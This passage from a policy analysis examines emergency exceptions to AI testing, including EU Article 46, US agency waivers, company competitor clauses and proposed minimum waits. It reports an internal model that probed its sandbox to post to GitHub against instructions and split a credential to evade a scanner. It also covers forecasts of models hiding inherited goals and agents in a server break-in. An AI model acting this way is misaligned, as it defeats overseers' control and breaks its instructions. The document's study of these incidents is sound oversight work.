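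If Schneier is right that other models were as good, the case for the arrangement is weaker, because defenders would not have needed special access and keeping Mythos from the public would not have kept similar tools from attackers. For years, people and older software had missed the three flaws that Anthropic described, but another AI model of the time might still have been able to find them.

The threat itself is real. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker who used several AI agents to find ways for malware to escape detection. It also describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to break into devices in February 2026. This attacker relied on stolen passwords and on devices without multi-factor authentication. Ordinary security measures would probably have stopped that attack, but Mythos would not have.

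Limited release also has drawbacks. Anthropic chose who got the model, so a small company outside the program had to wait for a larger one to find and fix flaws in the software they shared. Independent researchers had less chance to check the company's claims. A few dozen organizations looking for software flaws also reveal much less about how a model behaves than millions of people using it for all kinds of tasks. Anthropic stood to gain from the publicity and from later sales to the same partners, although this doesn't make its warning false.

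Anthropic widened access in stages, first adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries and then, in October, opening three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. It developed the more restricted Fable for the public. Mythos users still need vetting, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. April's emergency measure has become a permanent system, but it seems easier to justify than the old COVID-19 authorizations because general users got a safer product and people with looser access are still watched more closely.

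### Commercial competition

AI companies' safety policies contain a different kind of exception, which lets a company relax its requirements because a rival has not met them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

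Anthropic's policy at that time had a similar clause. The company could lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 warns that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, but gives no detailed procedure.

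The argument for these clauses is that a company's safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people a month try to misuse a company's model, and its filters stop 900 of them. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no filters, and 600 of the 900 switch to it, the company's filters still stop 300 people. The argument depends on nearly everyone switching, and a company with sales at stake has a strong incentive to believe they would.

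A competitor clause also fails the second of the five questions. The health agency hopes to reduce the harm from the infection by deploying its model early, but OpenAI does nothing to reduce the harm from a rival's model by loosening its own safeguards. It only limits its own losses, and the public then faces risks from two poorly protected models.

The usual reply is that a careful company must stay near the frontier to do useful safety research and influence its rivals. This may be a good reason to stay in business, but the company would still need to show that its existing safeguards threaten its survival. OpenAI's conditions are fairly demanding, and requiring it to announce any change is valuable. But its promise to remain more protective than the rival sets only a relative standard. If a second company loosens its safeguards in response to the first, and a third does so in response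 to the second, each can truthfully claim to be slightly safer than the worst company.

In principle, this kind of urgency can end. If the rival adds safeguards or withdraws its model, the reason for the exception is gone, and the company should restore its own safeguards. But by then customers will have grown used to the looser version, and another rival may have taken the first one's place.

### Does delay widen the gap between internal and public models?

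*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, makes the strongest general case against delay without relying on any particular rival. The group forecasts AI development and is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The essay's author worries about the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can see.

In the essay's argument, a company first uses a model internally for AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor. If the first model has goals its developers did not intend, the successor may inherit them. By the time anyone tests the successor for public release, it may be able to hide the problem or persuade people to release it anyway. Strict tests before public release would come too late, because the dangerous decision was to let the first model do the research.

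Delaying public release also does harm. While a model is withheld, officials and the public underestimate what AI can do, so they respond too slowly. A few people control the most powerful systems, and outside researchers can't study those systems or use them to work on safety. The author thinks releasing a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, loses most of the benefits of full release. The author recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

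The essay's examples include the US government's recent export controls on Claude Fable and limits on the release of GPT-5.6. The limits on GPT-5.6 began as a request. In late June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted a short list of trusted partners to get the model first and would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from conversations with two White House offices and that cybersecurity was the main concern. This was apparently the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

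Weeks earlier, on June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, which Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes as voluntary. Three days later, he told national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay. The same government was using urgency to justify speeding up one group's access and security to justify slowing down another's. It is not contradictory to trust soldiers with a model before the public, but both policies widen the gap that worries the essay's author.

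Restrictions can also block the wrong users. According to Anthropic's notices, Mythos 5, which only vetted partners had, became unavailable, and the company restored access for a set of US organizations after the government lifted export controls. Defenders thus lost a tool that Anthropic had given them to help them stay ahead of attackers.

The author treats misuse as a serious objection, because holding back the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe would probably reduce the danger in the short term. The effect is less clear over the next one to five years, because wider access also lets more defenders prepare and helps people learn about the risks gradually. In the longer term, the author suspects that delay does more harm than good. The answer may also differ between threats. Biological weapons are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but having a model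 refuse dangerous requests hampers defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity.

The author thinks the most serious objection may be that public models help every developer do AI research, so releasing them may speed up the whole field. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this, but is "far from confident" that policies that delay release do more harm than good.

The break-in at Hugging Face, in which an internal model took part, supports the first part of the argument. But it doesn't show that earlier release would have helped, and the account of a model passing on its goals until a successor takes over is still a forecast.

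Even if the forecast is right, the argument mostly supports testing earlier. Tests before internal use, like those OpenAI required for Astra, delay both internal and public use, so they do not widen the gap between the two. The essay goes further and suggests that a model nearly able to automate AI research should be released to the public before the company uses it for that research.

The length of the delay matters too. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since February 24, and the essay objected to a gap of about four months. Cancelling outside tests that usually last about a week would barely narrow that gap, and it would remove one of the few ways outsiders learn about a model before release. The argument gives good reason to question long restrictions on access but does little to justify skipping a week of tests.

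### Why a race has no natural end

An epidemic wave eventually passes, even if officials are slow to withdraw the permissions they granted during it. Hospitals can tell it is passing when admissions fall. In a race between countries or companies, nobody has a similar measure to show that the emergency is over.

A country can claim urgency whether it is behind or ahead. Hegseth wrote that the United States must build on its existing lead, and that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future". If both positions justify haste, the justification will remain no matter who is leading.

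Haste can also prolong the emergency when the urgency comes from competition. If the Pentagon skips tests to deploy a model sooner, a rival military may notice and do the same, and American officials can then cite the rival's speed as a reason to skip more tests. Companies with competitor clauses can push one another in the same way. Each side may be responding sensibly to the other, and both may end up with less reliable systems and no lasting advantage. An epidemic is different, because a health agency that uses its model early does not make the virus spread faster.

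The exceptions also soon overlap. The Pentagon cleared eight AI companies for its most highly classified networks in May 2026, up from one. If each releases a new model every three months, a new 30-day deadline will start about every 11 days. Staff would never return to normal testing between emergencies, so the shorter schedule would become the standard. The same may happen at other agencies. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI policy (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

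Cyber defence comes closer to having an end point. The case for giving defenders Mythos first weakens once attackers have comparable models, or once maintainers have fixed the flaws it found. But the next model will find new flaws, and Anthropic expects the defensive work to take years.

A race has no set end date, so officials have to choose when exceptions expire. NSPM-11 limits one kind of exception to a year. Under it, an agency can keep working with a supplier that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, but the head of the agency must report the exception to the White House in writing within 30 days. Hegseth's memorandum sets no time limit on the testing waivers that his board can grant.

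## What do current AI rules and proposals allow in an emergency?

Other written exceptions for AI are more detailed than the Pentagon's, and most are harder to use. The EU AI Act has one for high-risk systems, and the White House budget office has another for civilian agencies. Developers of frontier models need an exception less, because most of their testing is voluntary.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system normally has to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the act's requirements, before anyone uses it. Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act, allow a system into use while the assessment continues.

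The authority can grant permission only for exceptional reasons: public security, or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. Someone must make a justified request for a specific system, and the permission applies only in the authority's own country. An attack on the power grid would probably qualify, but a company's fear of losing customers to a rival would not.

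The authority must also conclude that the system complies with the act's substantive requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 46 therefore postpones the conformity assessment without lowering the standard. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 130*, the official explanation of the exception, could easily mislead readers because it mentions systems that have not undergone the assessment but leaves out the condition that they must still comply.

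This condition may be hard to apply in an emergency. An authority that has had a system for three days must reach the same conclusion as a full assessment would, using whatever evidence the developer already has. Article 46 sets no minimum for that evidence. The FDA can acknowledge more uncertainty because it only has to find that a product "may be effective". A European official who believes a system would save lives but can't yet show that it is accurate enough must either refuse it or claim more confidence than the evidence supports.

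The permission lasts for a "limited period" while the assessment goes on, and the assessment must finish without undue delay. Tying the permission to the assessment improves on the EUA, which depends on a declaration that the health secretary can leave in place for years. But Article 46 sets no maximum length for that period, so the permission could last a long time if the assessment is slow.

Police and civil protection authorities may start using an AI system without authorization in an urgent case of public security, or when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request authorization during or after the use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all its results and outputs.

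Discarding the outputs will not always undo the harm. Suppose a civil protection agency uses a model to decide where to send ambulances first during a flood. Deleting the model's rankings afterwards will not help the people who waited longest because the model wrongly put their street last. The rankings may also be the best evidence of how often the model was wrong, so deleting them at once would make it harder for the agency to learn from the mistake.

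The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states of each permission, although it need not pass on sensitive operational data about police work. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, the permission counts as justified. Another member state can object, and so can the Commission if it thinks the permission breaks EU law or the finding of compliance is unfounded. The Commission then consults the country and the companies involved and decides whether the permission is justified. If it is not, the national authority must withdraw it.

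Section 564 has no comparable check by outsiders, but the European check is slow. Article 46 does not suspend use while an objection is pending, so a system could run for well over 15 days before anyone outside the country stopped it.

The health agency probably could not use Article 46, because a model that predicts who will need intensive care would probably count as a medical device. Medical devices and some other products come under older EU product laws, and only the exceptions in those laws apply to AI in those products.

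Article 46 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to amend the act. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the agreed text, explains that the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national arrangements for assessing those systems were late. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 that the high-risk requirements could start as late as December 2027 for most uses. Until those requirements apply, nobody needs an exception from the procedure for proving compliance. Once they do, an authority with unfinished standards and inexperienced assessors will struggle to judge within days whether a system complies.

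### Waivers in US civilian agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the American rules for government use of AI. Vought directs the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and his memorandum is usually called M-25-21. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment that covers the expected benefit. These rules do not apply to national security systems or to the intelligence agencies.

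The agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the requirements for a specific system. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The first ground fits the case for early use quite closely. In the worked example with a detection time of 30 days, waiting for the tests lost far more than the tests would have saved. If the health agency were a US federal body, its chief AI officer could write down that calculation and waive the tests. The second ground is much looser because it requires neither an emergency nor any gain in safety. An agency could use it to keep an old system that staff depend on. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to make high-impact AI comply with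 the rules or stop using it, so some probably needed waivers for systems already in use.

An American waiver can go further than a permission under Article 46 because the officer can waive pre-deployment testing, so a system may be deployed without anyone knowing whether it is accurate. Under Article 46, the European authority still has to find that the system is accurate and secure enough.

Vought did attach several duties to this power. The officer cannot delegate it to subordinates, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days with its scope, justification and evidence, and must reassess the waiver if conditions change significantly. The officer must also certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and can revoke it at any time. Where the law allows, the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, or state publicly that it has no active waivers. Requiring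 that statement is sensible because outsiders could not otherwise tell an agency with no waivers from one that has failed to disclose them.

Vought gives the power to waive the tests to the chief AI officer, who is also supposed to "champion" the agency's AI goals and promote adoption. This conflict of interest is the weak point of the waiver process, and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board has the same problem. The chief AI officer must set up an independent review of high-impact uses before anyone accepts the risk, which helps, but the officer alone certifies each year that a waiver should continue. Waivers have no end date, and no outside body has to agree to them.

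An agency may also avoid the waiver process by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Certain categories of use are presumed high-impact, but an official can determine in writing that a particular use does not meet the definition. If doctors make the final decision and the model's output is only one of several things they consider, an official could argue that the output is not a "principal basis" for treatment. But Vought wrote that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a doctor's involvement is not enough to exclude a system. The agency must also publish a summary of any such determination.

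Pilot programs get a separate exemption from the minimum practices. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it and keep a central record. When possible, the agency must let people who may interact with the AI opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

The exemption suits a trial in which thirty doctors use the intensive-care model before every hospital gets it. But Vought set no limit on the number of users or days, so an agency could call a year-long program in 40 hospitals a pilot. It is also unclear whether a patient "interacts" with a model that only the doctor sees. If not, this rule gives the patient no right to refuse, even though the patient bears most of the risk.

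### Frontier models

In the United States, a company that wants to release a frontier model quickly usually doesn't need a federal testing waiver, because no federal test is mandatory. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework President Trump ordered in June 2026 was finished by its deadline in early August. The framework provides for testing models, before they reach the wider public, to see whether they can carry out cyberattacks. The government invites companies to take part, but they can decline.

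A voluntary system is flexible in an emergency, but it leaves a poorer record than a formal waiver. A chief AI officer who waives a test has to write down the reason, while a company that declines a test, or gives the testers two days instead of ten, may never have to explain why.

State laws mainly address what happens after something goes wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, so any exception for urgency is likely to be one the company wrote itself, like the competitor clauses.

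These deadlines limit how long a company can wait to report an incident, but not how long it takes to notice one. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. Even if the alert had counted as a critical safety incident, which is doubtful, a 15-day deadline would not have expired until July 12. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 30, early enough for an official to ask why the test was still running.

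Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would let the government block dangerous models. This emergency power is for stopping a model quickly, whereas Article 46 is for starting to use one quickly. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before an advanced model is released. If Congress passed it, developers and agencies would have a federal approval requirement to seek exceptions from, and the wording of any urgency clause would matter a great deal.

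### A minimum wait before internal use

All of these rules apply mainly to release or use outside the developer. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, proposes a rule for use inside the developer. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of a model, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after that, it could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have some faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear over long tasks or when many copies work together.

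The rule would apply only to models that are above a minimum level of ability and substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer could keep training a version during the wait. annawang considered also blocking training of the next version, but thought developers would then submit fewer versions for testing.

The proposal's emergency clause would let the auditor authorize early use of one named version, only to respond to a specific incident. In the proposal's example, a harmful model is already doing damage, and the developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed number of days, though the proposal doesn't specify how many.

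This is probably the most carefully limited of the exceptions. It applies to one named version and one named use, someone other than the developer decides, and a second body must review the decision soon afterwards. It would also exclude most of the claims of urgency that people made about AI in 2025 and 2026, because neither a rival's next release nor the prospect that attackers will have a better model in three months is an incident.

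The clause is less clear about what evidence the auditor needs. A patched model trained in a hurry may have the same fault as the model it is supposed to stop, or a new one, and the auditor would have to judge this before the normal tests were finished. The developer may also have caused the incident, which would give it a strong interest in convincing the auditor that its new model will fix the problem. Requiring a minimum set of tests, perhaps lasting hours, would make the clause much safer.

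In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for legislation. They include independent testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and "speed limits" on the use of AI to build better AI. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Anthropic has begun with a commitment to wait 14 days.

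Anthropic's 14-day trial includes ten working days, as many as METR had with Mythos 5.1 and half the European Commission's benchmark of 20. miclchen quotes a similar figure from AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, which says that evaluating a substantially new system often takes 20 business days or more. The wait that Amodei proposes for the whole industry would be roughly two to three times as long as these two standards suggest.

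Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is fairly small because researchers carry on with the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock count this against the proposal, since Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. But if the old model is nearly as good, a company loses little by testing the new one first, and would need an unusual emergency to justify using it early.

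Anthropic announced three other delays in the same essay, and people can easily confuse them:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
- It delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

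The quotations in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) cover the first two, although the headline describes the six weeks as a delay to the release. The paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shows that the six weeks apply to training. In it, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted that delay and that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

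Six weeks is a long delay in such a race, so the decision is some evidence against the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. It is weaker evidence that the delays will last as long as they should. According to Johnson, Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic will judge that progress itself, when its rivals may already have released new models. It has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access", so outsiders may at least be able to see the basis for its judgment.

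### How OpenAI ended a pause

OpenAI faced the same decision earlier in 2026, when it had to choose how soon to restore staff access to a model it had withdrawn. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The company gave a limited number of staff access, monitored the model, and soon saw behaviour that its tests had missed.

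In one case, staff told the model to post its benchmark results only to the company's internal chat, although the benchmark's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential in two and reassembled it later so that the scanner would not recognise it.

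OpenAI paused internal access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop the session. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

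OpenAI can be criticized for ending the pause without first publishing the conditions for doing so. Its account gives no target for the share of bad actions the monitor had to catch, no minimum number of replays and no definition of "low-severity". One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out and did nothing. Another company might have judged that action by what it was meant to do and kept the pause in place.

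The decision may still have been right. OpenAI restored only limited access, kept monitoring, and described its mistakes in more detail than it had to. Nobody could have written a perfect threshold in advance for failures that nobody had seen before, but OpenAI could have set a threshold after the pause began and before it ran the replays, much as the FDA fixed its standard for COVID-19 vaccines before it saw the trial results.

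The restored safeguards also covered only part of OpenAI's internal use, and not the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The episode also raises a difficulty for annawang's proposal, which would have allowed only safety testing during the wait, because OpenAI found the faults through staff using the model for real work. Testers could imitate some of that work by giving the model long, realistic tasks in a secure environment. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. That seems right, but it is a better argument for a small monitored trial after the tests than for a shorter wait.

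### The exceptions beside section 564

Of the four written exceptions below, only Section 564, the law behind the EUA, requires officials to find that a product's likely benefits outweigh its risks and that no adequate alternative is available. An EU authority has to find that an AI system meets the act's requirements, which a harmless but useless system might do. A chief AI officer at a US agency can waive the impact assessment, in which the agency would have stated the expected benefit.

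Section 564 also does the most to inform the people affected, at least for unapproved products. Article 46 requires the authority to inform other governments, and under M-25-21 the agency publishes a summary, but a patient in an emergency department is unlikely to have read it.

| | Section 564 | Article 46 | M-25-21 waiver | annawang's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FDA, after the health secretary's declaration | National market surveillance authority | The agency's own chief AI officer | An auditor, then a standards body or legislature |
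| Grounds | Serious threat, possible effectiveness, benefits above risks, no adequate alternative | Public security, life and health, environment, key infrastructure | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Response to one specific incident |
| What may be skipped | Full proof that the product works | Completion of the conformity assessment, but not the requirements | Any minimum practice, including testing | The rest of the minimum wait |
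| How long | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes | A "limited period" of no fixed length | No end date, but yearly certification | Only for that incident, unless revoked sooner |
| Who is told | The public, health workers and recipients | The Commission and other member states | OMB within 30 days, and the public in summary | The body that confirms or revokes |
| On refusal | No emergency use | No early use; police and civil protection must stop and discard outputs | The agency must comply or stop using the AI | The developer must finish the wait |

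## What criteria and safeguards should a fast track for AI meet?

A fast track for AI would let people use a system in an emergency before testers have finished evaluating it. Section 564, Article 46, the M-25-21 waiver and annawang's proposal each have something worth copying and a serious gap. For example, Section 564 sets no end date, and annawang's proposal sets no minimum standard of evidence.

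### Published schemes for conditional permission

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes five decisions about an AI system: deploy it, restrict it, pass the decision to a higher authority, fix it and retest, or stop it. "Restrict" is the closest to an emergency use authorization (EUA). It allows use while evidence is incomplete, but only within a stated scope, scale, duration and population. A named person must authorize it, and the permission expires on a set date.

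Srivastava also argues that capping the number of users is not enough if an unresolved fault could cause severe or irreversible harm. There must also be a control outside the model, with evidence that it works, to prevent that harm from reaching people. If an army lets only 1% of its units use an untested targeting model, the cap reduces the number of wrong strikes, but each of those units can still hit the wrong building.

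*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes scoring each system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, harm to third parties, human control and auditability. A regulator could then approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Each decision would apply to one use in one jurisdiction. In high-risk uses, the system would have to pass on all five criteria, so a very accurate model with an unreliable off switch would fail. Certificates would expire, and revocations would be public.

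It is sensible not to let accuracy make up for a missing off switch. The scores are harder to defend in an emergency, because scoring harm to third parties requires standard tests, which a new use is unlikely to have. Srivastava's scheme uses no scores. Neither scheme has a track record, and Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated his.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for withdrawing a model. It lists five ways to restrict a model already in use: block certain users, limit how often people can use it, remove a capability, forbid a purpose, or shut it down. It recommends that developers decide in advance what would trigger each.

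### The criteria and where they come from

The table combines these proposals with existing rules for medicines or US civilian agencies. Extending those rules to a fast track for AI is a matter of judgment. Requirements marked "Inference" rest mainly on what happened to particular products.

| Stage | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A specific, dated emergency, declared by someone other than the developer | Section 564; annawang's proposal |
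| Entry | A plausible benefit from this system, and no adequate tested alternative | Section 564 |
| Entry | Harm that people can stop and, as far as possible, undo | Inference, drawing on Srivastava |
| Evidence | A short list of tests that nobody may waive | Inference from hydroxychloroquine and the COVID-19 prediction models |
| Use | One version, with named users and purposes | annawang's proposal; Srivastava |
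| Use | A cap on scale, and a staged rollout by lot where possible | Srivastava for the cap; inference from RECOVERY for the lot |
| Use | Full logs and an independent monitor | Inference from plasma and RECOVERY |
| Use | Stopping thresholds fixed beforehand, and a rehearsed withdrawal | O'Brien and colleagues; the rehearsal is an inference |
| Use | Notice to those affected, and compensation | Section 564 and the PREP Act; better compensation is an inference |
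| End | Expiry within 90 days, with renewal only on new evidence | Inference from the EU's one-year medicine licences |
| End | A date for each postponed test | US accelerated approval rules of 2022 |
| End | Publication of every grant and refusal | M-25-21 for waivers; refusals are an inference |

### Conditions for entry

A health minister or a national cybersecurity agency could declare the emergency. The declaration should name the threat and the date it began, and say what would count as its end. The developer can apply for permission but should have no part in the declaration. Officials whose job is to get AI into use quickly should also have no part in it, which would rule out the arrangement at the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board.

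The applicant should then list each step from the model's output to the benefit. For example, a triage model might flag a patient so that a nurse examines her within an hour and a doctor moves her to intensive care before she collapses. If the hospital has no free intensive care beds, an earlier warning may not help anyone. Writing down the steps takes an hour and could expose problems like this, which no accuracy test would find.

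Evaluators should give the alternative the same test as the new system. If a hospital's existing early-warning score catches 80% of at-risk patients and the new model catches 84%, the case for urgency depends on the four additional patients caught of every 100 at risk.

A workable reversibility requirement would be that someone can intervene between the model's mistake and the harm, and that switching the model off would prevent further harm. Requiring literally all harm to be reversible would exclude every medical use, because a patient can die after a wrong rating. To apply the workable requirement, a fast track could use Srivastava's classification of an AI agent's actions, which separates actions with no outside effect, those that a system can reverse automatically, those that take effort to reverse, and those that are irreversible. A fast-track system should not take an irreversible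 action without a person's approval, and publishing a model's weights should never qualify for the fast track.

### Which tests can wait?

A test can wait until after deployment if its result will still be useful when it arrives, unless severe and irreversible harm could happen first. The division below is an inference from that principle.

| Test | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on past cases of the intended use, including vulnerable groups | Before use | It puts nobody at risk and may take only days |
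| Switching the system off and returning to the old method | Before use | Every later safeguard depends on it |
| Security against theft, and containment of agents | Before use | Nobody can recall stolen weights or undo an attack on outsiders |
| Dangerous abilities and resistance to misuse | Before use by anyone; testers may narrow the misuse tests for a few vetted users | Strangers will look for weaknesses, and so may a vetted user |
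| Whether staff notice the system's mistakes | Before use, if safety depends on human review | Reviewers may approve whatever they see |
| Rare faults with minor effects | During use | Real use produces far more cases than a test |
| Performance in other uses | Later, if those uses stay blocked | It has no bearing on the emergency |
| Effect on deaths or other outcomes | During use | Only real use can reveal it |

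Evaluators should choose the pass mark before they see any results. Srivastava would accept a claim about a failure rate only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below a limit fixed in advance. A limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 independent trials without a failure. A computer may get through that many test questions in an hour, but if each trial needs a doctor's judgment, the agency will probably have to accept a higher limit and add another safeguard.

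Human review is the safeguard people are most likely to take on trust. Srivastava would give it credit only after reviewers had been tested with deliberate errors under a realistic workload. A hospital could mix 20 wrong ratings into a busy shift's worth of simulated cases. If the doctors catch only eight, having a doctor make the final decision provides much less protection than it seems to.

### Conditions during use

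A fast track should permit only the uses that the evidence supports. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a model that drafts messages for a clinician to check. Evidence that it does this well doesn't establish that it can safely advise patients on its own. The paper also warns that a limit written only in technical documents may have little effect on what staff do. If a hospital buys a general model for triage, removing the box where staff can type any question would work better than a memo asking them not to use it.

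The permission should also name the version of the system it covers. Srivastava proposes that the larger a change is, the more of the existing evidence should lapse. A small patch might need only a review, while a major update to the model would invalidate the tests that depend on the old one. Developers should avoid replacing a model automatically during an emergency.

Regulators could widen use in steps, for instance from ten hospitals to 50 and then to all of them, deciding at each step whether to expand further and choosing the early hospitals by lottery. A log should record the AI system's version, the input, the output and what the user did next, and someone must link these records to what happened to the patient.

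*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls existing monitoring sporadic and reactive. It cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for post-deployment surveillance, and it recommends monitoring methods with known rates of false alarms and missed problems.

Whoever monitors the system should not work for the developer or the office that wants it, and should be able to suspend it without their permission. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests tracking how often staff override the system and whether its failures are concentrated in particular groups. If doctors ignore nine out of ten of a model's warnings, it may be doing little good even though it has harmed nobody.

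Hospitals need to rehearse withdrawing the model because people forget how they worked without it. Each hospital could switch it off for a shift, with little warning, before the launch and perhaps once a month afterwards.

People affected should know that the system is in use, that testing is unfinished and how to refuse it where refusal is possible. A public fund should compensate people it injures, who should have at least three years to claim and a right to appeal to someone independent. Some claims would be easier to prove than vaccine injury claims because the log would record what the model advised and when, though it would not show whether a different rating would have saved the patient. A developer that disclosed a fault could reasonably have some protection from lawsuits, but one that knowingly hid a fault should have none.

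### Conditions for ending

Ninety days is an estimate of how long it takes to collect useful evidence, and some permissions should be much shorter. Each postponed test needs a date within that period. If the date passes without a result, the permission should end unless the regulator publicly explains the delay and allows one short extension. Neither continued demand for the system nor an absence of complaints should count as new evidence.

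Recent American practice shows why publishing the rules matters. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch within 12 days of its limited release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That was fast, but there were no public rules for the decision. Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework that followed was still unpublished on October 13.

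Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries that a government could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. It wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts when a government restricts a model. The same reasoning applies when a government relaxes a model's tests. Publishing refusals would also let a regulator see that another agency had already turned down the same system.

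### A model that finds software flaws during an attack

In this hypothetical case, on March 3 attackers start exploiting a flaw in software that controls the pumps at 200 water utilities. The national cybersecurity agency declares an incident. The software probably has other flaws like it. An AI developer has a new model that seems very good at finding such flaws, but testers need three more weeks with it.

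The emergency is specific and has a date. To check whether the new model would help and whether a released model would do as well, the agency can test the new model and the best released one on old code containing 20 flaws that the software's maker has fixed but never made public. If the new model finds 14 and the released one finds 6, the case for using the new model is strong. If both find 14, the agency should use the released model.

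The worst dangers are that the model attacks outside systems or that someone steals its list of flaws. Astra occasionally ignored instructions in UK AISI's simulations, so instructions alone are not enough to prevent such attacks. The agency should run the model on machines with no outside connection, and test that isolation first.

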